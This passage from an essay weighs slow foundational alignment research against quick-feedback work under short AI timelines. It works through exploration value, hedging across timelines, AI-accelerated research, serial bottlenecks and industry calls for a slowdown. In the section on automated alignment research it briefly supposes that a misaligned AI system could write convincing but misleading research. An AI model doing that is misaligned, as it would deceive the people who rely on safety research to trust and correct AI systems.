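The model probably overestimates the value of slow research when time is short, because it allows some payoffs to arrive within weeks. A new drug has to go through trials before it can be used, and a new theory of agents would have to reach people who train models. If every payoff of a given kind takes at least two years, none of that kind will arrive within one year.

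Even so, short timelines do not automatically rule out slow research. With one year left, the share of payoffs that arrive in time is about five times as large for the quick research in the table as for the slow research. A slow project could still be the better choice if it cost the same, was as likely to succeed and would be worth more than five times as much. Defenders of agent foundations might well claim that the concepts they hope to find would be worth that much more.

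### Why exploring pays less when time is short

Undirected research also helps researchers find out which lines of work are promising. They can act on what they learn only in the time that remains, so this exploration loses value as a deadline approaches.

Suppose a funder can choose between two kinds of project in each round of grants. The familiar kind succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and each success is worth 1, so its average value is 0.6 a round. The unfamiliar kind has a fixed success rate that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Its first project therefore has a 50 per cent chance of success, which is worse than the familiar kind, but the funder learns from the result. If the project succeeds, the funder should give the next unfamiliar project a two in three chance of success. After a failure, that chance drops to one in three, and the funder should go back to the familiar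 kind.

With two rounds, trying the unfamiliar kind first is worth 0.5 in the first round. In the second, the funder is equally likely to stay with it, expecting 2/3, or switch to the familiar kind, expecting 0.6. The total is 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6, or about 1.13. Two rounds of the familiar kind are worth 1.2. The table shows the results for up to four rounds, assuming the funder makes the best choice after each result.

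| Rounds left | Familiar kind throughout | Unfamiliar kind first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.43 |

Exploring becomes worthwhile only when four rounds are left, and then only barely. The unfamiliar projects are the same in every row, and only the length of time the funder can use the information changes.

A round lasts as long as researchers need to learn whether a line of work is promising. If that takes a year and the deadline is a year away, only one round is left. But a year has room for 26 of the two-week trials that Google DeepMind's interpretability team allows. Short timelines are thus a reason to prefer exploration with quick feedback, not to stop exploring. The example also gives every success the same value. If success on the unfamiliar project were worth 2 instead of 1, that project would be the better choice even with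 one round left, because its expected value would be 1, compared with 0.6 for the familiar project.

### Planning for several dates

The most common reply is that nobody knows the timelines, so a funder should support some research that pays off only if AI develops slowly. If a funder thinks it equally likely that one year or 24 years remain, research with a 17-year median lag would deliver an average of 33 per cent of its payoffs in time, compared with 4 per cent if one year were certain. About 94 per cent of those timely payoffs would come in the 24-year case. Zvi takes the fast forecasts seriously, but he also says that a plan which works only if the decisive events happen in 2027 is not a good plan.

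This is a good argument for not abandoning slow research, but it doesn't show that the funder should start more of it now. A funder could spend the next year on quick projects and turn to slow ones if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher. The slow research would then have 23 years left instead of 24, and about 61 per cent of its payoffs would arrive in time instead of 62 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the funder can stop and restart a field at will. If Karikó's colleagues had let her go in the 1990s, no funder could have brought her mRNA programme back in 2005 just by offering a grant. A small field such as agent foundations depends on a few people who have spent years on it. Uncertainty about timelines is therefore a stronger reason to keep existing researchers employed than to recruit many new ones.

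### Can AI shorten the lag?

Another reply is that AI might do in months what used to take researchers years. In automated alignment research, AI systems do much of the work of alignment researchers, such as proposing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. OpenAI's target for 2028 includes a system that can do this.

AI would shorten some lags more than others. A system trained on most of the scientific literature might identify sooner than a person would that an old result, such as Fermat's theorem or sparse coding, helps with a new problem. That would make old undirected research more useful, but it is not a reason to fund new undirected research.

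Faster research also doesn't help if AI capabilities speed up equally. If AI doubles the speed of all research, a median lag of 17 years shrinks to 8.5, but developers make five years' progress on capabilities in two and a half. The share of payoffs that arrive in time is still 18 per cent. That share rises only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

The evidence so far suggests the opposite. The acceleration METR measured was in capabilities, and Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same pattern in software engineering. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on some tasks that take people years, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. They would succeed nine times in ten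 only on much shorter tasks, closer to hours or days. An unreliable system can still be very useful for writing software that can be tested, because people can throw away the versions that fail.

Many alignment results are harder to check, especially those about systems that do not exist yet. If AI systems produced a thousand proposals for controlling future systems, people would still have to decide which to believe, and a misaligned system might write convincing but misleading research. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck even for automating software engineering.

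AI systems also still depend on people for the most important work. METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR expects fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon. If it does, the case for slow human research now would be weaker, because trustworthy AI researchers could later repeat a decade of it in much less time. The most urgent human research would then be whatever people need to be able to trust those systems.

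### Work that has to be done in order

Even very fast researchers must do some work in sequence, because some questions only make sense after somebody has answered earlier ones. For example, the MIT group could look for a trapdoor function only after Diffie and Hellman had explained the need for one. After researchers answer a question, people must still turn the answer into something that others will use.

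Suppose a result needs six years of research, which AI can speed up tenfold, and four years of adoption, which it cannot speed up. The payoff then arrives in 4.6 years instead of ten, only about twice as fast. Even instant research would leave the four years of adoption. NIST needed eight years to turn largely existing mathematics into its first quantum-resistant standards, because it had to collect proposals, let people attack them and choose among them.

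Alignment researchers inside AI companies can sometimes put findings to use much faster. Anthropic's researchers could use their partial understanding of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in safety tests of that model, without waiting for a standards agency. Adoption is likely to be slower when a method makes models more expensive, or when competing companies and governments all have to accept it.

Developers of more capable AI face delays of this kind too. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead allowed for "unknown serial bottlenecks" in the stage between AI that can replace a company's software engineers and AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything. He made this stage last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. But METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop capabilities research from accelerating further. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments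 in parallel and compare the scores, whereas people trying to work out what an agent is may have to settle one idea before they can state the next. If so, acceleration leaves alignment theory further behind, and adding researchers won't be enough without more calendar time.

### Buying time

Larsen and colleagues proposed delaying AI in 2022, and company leaders have since endorsed a version of the idea. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world might need "the option to buy time" and lacked the tools to do it. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes obstacles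 to a slowdown, including competition with China, the companies' wish for profit and opposition from President Trump.

Agreement has so far produced little delay. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws or real enforcement. On 30 November Amodei proposed, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can afford such rules and start-ups cannot.

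Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, but had not stopped smaller-scale research. If one year remained and research payoffs had a median lag of 17 years, 4.0 per cent of them would arrive in time. A six-week halt across the whole field would raise that share to 4.4 per cent, and a ten-year halt would raise it to 36 per cent.

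Short delays are therefore useful mainly for work that is nearly finished or gives quick results, such as better monitoring and security. That may be enough if Amodei is right that careful developers can make the risks very small. Zvi disputes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If safety requires a new understanding of agents or of neural networks, a few weeks will rarely be long enough to find it.

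MIRI, where Garrabrant and Demski had defended curiosity in 2018, decided in January 2024 to put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of its best-known researchers, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers.

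MIRI judged that the time premise failed for alignment research as things stood, so it tried to gain more time. It did not decide that theory was worthless, and it planned to continue some research. Its strategy makes sense only if a halt is achievable, which the events of autumn 2026 leave in doubt. A halt would also do little for the slowest problems unless people were still working on them, so even a funder that spends most of its money on gaining time has a reason to keep supporting a few researchers who work on those problems.
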